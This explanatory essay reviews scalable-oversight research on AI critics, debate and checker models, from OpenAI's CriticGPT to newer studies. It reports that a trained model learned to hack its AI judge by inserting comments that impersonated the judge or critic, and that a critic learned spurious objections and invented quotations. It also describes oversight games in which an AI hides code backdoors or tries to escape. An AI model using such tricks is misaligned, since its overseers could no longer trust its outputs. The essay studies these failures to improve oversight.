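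Leike moved in the other direction, joining OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and RRM. The 2022 paper described its experiment with human labelers as a first test of two-step RRM, the method he had helped invent. Research on debate also continued elsewhere. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research with a collaborator at Anthropic, names debate between AI systems before a human judge as the group's main agenda. Irving helped devise the prover-estimator version of debate.

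This pattern fits the idea that labs pursue the methods their researchers believe in, but it doesn't prove that Leike opposed debate. His team simulated a debate in 2022, and a year later he still counted debate among OpenAI's plans. His background may better explain why OpenAI built critics first than why it never built full debate.

Critics were also easier to use in OpenAI's existing work. CriticGPT could add comments to a task that ChatGPT's contractors were already doing. A debate would have needed a second trained model to answer the critic and would have given reviewers more to read. Leike told Filan that he wanted this kind of practical test. He said that if his team was doing its job well, its methods should help align the next model, such as GPT-5.

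OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, when Leike and Sutskever left, less than a year after announcing it. The CriticGPT paper, published the following month, names the team's scalable oversight group as its source. OpenAI had chosen to start with critics at least two years earlier, so the breakup can't explain that choice. It may help explain why the company published no larger experiment with debate or several levels of RRM afterward, since Leike had described the critic as an early step and the group that planned the later steps no longer existed.

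OpenAI continued to build critics rather than debaters with its Codex code reviewer, but that choice is not a judgment that debate doesn't work. Leike's 2023 explanation has also lost much of its force, because current models can do far more than the early GPT-4. If OpenAI still isn't training models to debate, the weakness of its models is no longer a convincing reason.

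## Does a reply or a second side improve on a single critique?

In recent tests where the judge could see the whole task, one critique usually helped about as much as a full debate. A reply to the critique seems to help mainly when the judge is weak. But when researchers trained a model and a critic against each other, the model learned to fool its judge more slowly than a model trained alone. OpenAI never trained its critics this way, so it probably lost more by leaving out this training than by leaving out the reply.

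### Judges who could not see the text

Most early tests of debate asked judges questions about short stories that they could not read in full, or at all. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument did not help people answer such questions, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In 2023, Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team and found that judges were more accurate with two debaters than with one consultant. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as single consultants did. However, the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, as Julian Michael pointed out in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With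 Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), his group trained a less credulous judge, and debate still improved accuracy. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the strongest alternative was double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two sides never respond to each other.

These results are hard to apply to code review because the judges were limited by lack of access to the text rather than by lack of skill. A second debater could help simply by quoting a passage that the first had left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' mistakes in the 2023 consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. When judges can read the story themselves, the advantage of debate shrinks. A person reviewing the /safedir function can already read every line of it, and needs help thinking of the /safedir_backup case.

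### One critique against a full debate

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model, the proposer, wrote programs for coding contests or solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids. A weaker model then judged whether each answer was correct, under one of four conditions:

- **Answer only:** the judge sees the proposer's answer.
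- **Consultancy:** the proposer also defends its answer in two speeches.
- **Single critique:** the judge sees the answer and a critic's opening assessment of it.
- **Debate:** after that assessment, the proposer and the critic each make two speeches.

The critic was a copy of the strong model. It could agree with the answer, and both sides could win, so it was more like an honest reviewer than an opponent.

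The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for "correct" verdicts and another for "incorrect" verdicts, then averages the two scores. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who approves all of them is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in a reviewed sample for which the judge had done its own checking.

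| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
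| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The speeches after the first critique did not measurably improve the judge's score. For the first pair in the table, the judge scored 66.1% with the answer only, 69.2% with consultancy, 84.6% with a single critique and 83.3% with a full debate. In all three pairs where debate helped, a single critique and a full debate led to the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time.

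Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. The gpt-oss judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. For the /safedir function, such a judge would note that the critic disagrees without comparing the two folder names.

In all five pairs, the strong model was better at judging answers than at producing them. That did not ensure that debate would help, because in two pairs the strong model was no better a judge than the weaker model. A critic also adds less as the judge improves. Replacing the 35B judge in the first pair with the 122B model raised consultancy to 80.5% while debate stayed at about 84%, so debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

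In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and a simpler prompt for the judge cut the first pair's gain to 7.3 points. The experiment also involved no training, so rebuttals might still be useful during training.

### People who lacked the knowledge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people who lacked knowledge of the subject rather than access to a text. They recruited 507 non-experts for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

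Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the final scores differ by only nine points. Debate also seemed to help people answer a related question that the debaters had not discussed, but that gain was not statistically significant.

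This is fairly good evidence that hearing two sides helps people more than hearing one that may be wrong, but it isn't evidence about whether replies help. Everyone who read a debate saw a case for the right answer, while half of the people with a consultant did not. No condition gave people only one answer and one critique, so the first exchange might account for the whole improvement.

AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite significant. Training will usually have to use an AI judge in place of people, and developers can't assume that what helps people will also help an AI judge.

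### When the gap in ability grows

A judge only slightly weaker than the debaters is also an easy case. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap widens. They had many language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

- **Debate:** the overseer judges a three-round debate.
- **Backdoor Code:** the overseer looks for a malicious flaw hidden in a program.
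- **Mafia:** a group of players tries to identify a secret enemy among them.
- **Wargames:** the overseer tries to keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

The researchers measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger, using the best number of intermediate models, each overseeing the next.

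| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best of the four games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other three. The judge is therefore hardly better than chance at this gap. The estimates fall in all four games as the gap grows.

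The trends in ability are more encouraging for debate. On most question sets, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, presumably because their opponents improved too. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mostly because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. The working backdoors that stronger models wrote were no harder to spot.

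### Training against an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used the judge's verdicts to train the model that wrote the answers, which none of the experiments above did. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI judge in place of the human raters. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult math problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and solved about 67% of the problems by itself.

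In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether its final answer is correct. Her reward, r, is the share of votes in her favor. In the debate version, the judge also reads a critique by Bob, who receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. One model plays both roles and learns from both. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

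The baseline model soon learned to hack its judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice did not develop the impersonation trick.

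| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Some of this stability may simply come from slower learning. To keep the two-player game stable, the team made each training update a quarter as large and used only half of each batch to train Alice. A model that learns more slowly may also take longer to learn how to cheat. Slower learning would less easily explain why the solutions also reached a higher peak.

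Bob's default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward favored attacking them, and by late in training he rarely conceded that a solution was correct. He pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote long critiques and won almost every game because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar project in which the solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

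In a side experiment, the researchers used known answers to reward Bob. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This resembles the discriminator-critique gap from 2022, though the judge may be partly responsible here, since its verdicts could be too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

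### What the reply adds

In the main experiment, Alice answers, Bob criticizes, and the judge decides. Nobody has an assigned answer to defend, and Alice can't reply. This format is much closer to CriticGPT than to the 2018 debate game. Unlike in CriticGPT's training, however, Bob gains exactly what Alice loses, and both keep adapting to each other. Critics that did not learn during training produced results no better than the judge alone. The findings therefore support the trained-critic format and debate's idea that the critic should be a real opponent.

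Kenton and colleagues tested a reply separately. With the normal judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique did not help in preliminary runs. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. A critique now helped, and adding a reply helped more. With the reply, training with the weakened judge brought Alice to nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. Although Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations, the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics.

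The research group Arcadia Alignment separated the same steps more cheaply, without any training, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest imitates the effect of training a proposer, and choosing the most damaging critiques imitates the effect of training a critic. The method takes about 52,500 model calls per problem, most of them for the replies, so the main experiment covered only 28 problems.

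On coding problems, choosing the judge's favorite solutions lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking. Adding a critique reversed the effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. A reply also helped on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. To check whether extra text explained the gains, the group gave the proposer as much extra thinking as the longest exchange. Debate still did better than this extra thinking on code and puzzles, but worse on proofs.

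In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, choosing stronger critiques made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, where critics had to keep learning. The most likely explanation is that a proposer has much less opportunity to find a fixed critic's weaknesses when picking from 50 solutions than over thousands of training steps. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that its method applied too little pressure for stronger critics to matter.

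### Checking the critic

A reply from Alice can expose a false criticism, and so can a second model that checks critiques. Shao and colleagues used such a model to keep their proof critic from inventing flaws, training it to predict experts' grades of the critic's reviews.

The checker also made it possible to label new proofs without people:

1. The critic reviews the same proof many times.
2. For every review that reports a flaw, the checker gives several opinions on whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
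3. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets full marks. The researchers discard any remaining cases or send them to experts.

Suppose five of eight reviews of a proof report no errors, two report a real gap, and one reports an error that doesn't exist. A majority vote would accept the proof. But if two confirmed findings are enough to reject a proof, and the checker confirms the two real ones, the proof is correctly rejected.

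This procedure replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition where the best human score was 90. That is impressive evidence for the whole system, but the experiments don't include a prover trained without the checker, so we don't know how much the checker contributed.

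*ScalePRM* (2025) uses a similar check on individual steps of a math solution. One model reviews another model's verification and judges whether each verdict was right and whether its explanation was valid. The reviewing model is instructed to consider how it would check each step without relying on the original verification.

Both systems add another reviewer rather than an opponent. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and their results fit this. But a checker trained on experts' grades may miss what the experts miss, and its training doesn't specifically reward finding the best defense of a proof.

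### Certifying an answer and learning to find it

Debate theory shows that a weak judge can certify the answers to very hard questions if the debaters play perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't mean training will produce a model that finds those answers. In the paper's version of the game, the debaters must learn what convinces the judge by playing many rounds, in which they see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers.

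In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the right verdict whatever Bob does. If she uses the weak one, the judge follows Bob's recommendation. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so she starts at random, keeps any combination that wins and drops any that loses.

She begins with the wrong answer and the weak argument one time in four. If Bob objects, she loses and tries something else, and on average she makes no more than 1.5 mistakes however long the game lasts. If Bob agrees, she wins and repeats the wrong answer forever.

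If Bob's goal is only to limit his losses in the worst case, he may have no reason to object, because in the worst case Alice always has the strong argument and he loses whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose measuring Bob by his regret, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. The problem is probably smaller in ordinary reinforcement learning, because it rewards Bob for each win. In the DeepMind experiment, he often conceded at first but soon learned not to.

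Even with the better goal, opposed debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. In another example, opposed debaters may give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while debaters who work together to learn the truth make at most one mistake. This result depends on a very weak standard of good play. Some questions force Alice to lose about half the time, so guessing at random on an easy question doesn't make her worst case any worse. A sensible learner would not guess on easy questions. The example is a warning about what the theory guarantees, not a prediction that real debaters will fail.

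Lechner and colleagues' result about mistaken judges is more worrying. In ordinary learning from feedback, if a small share of the feedback is wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually approaches that share. They prove that debate can be much more fragile. If the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then for some problems k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, even when the debaters cooperate. The 2018 theory assumed a reliable judge, but no experiment with people or language models has had one.

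### Three methods on one task

No published experiment appears to have trained a critic, a pair of debaters and a prover-verifier system on the same task with equal computation, then used human judges to compare the results. Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a critic, but with an AI judge and more training steps than the baseline needed. Elasky and colleagues separated the critique from the replies but did not train any models. Carro and colleagues used human judges but had no single-critique condition. In OpenAI's prover-verifier study, people judged the solutions without a critique or an opponent.

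A fair comparison would start every method from the same model and problems, and would count the computation spent on critics, verifiers and failed attempts. It would also need a rule about when to provide correct answers, since prover-verifier training requires them and debate does not. Giving every method the answers would remove debate's main advantage, but withholding them would rule out the prover-verifier game. One solution is to provide answers for some of the training problems, then test all the models on a harder subject for which they had no answers. The human judges should include both people who lack time and people who lack expertise.
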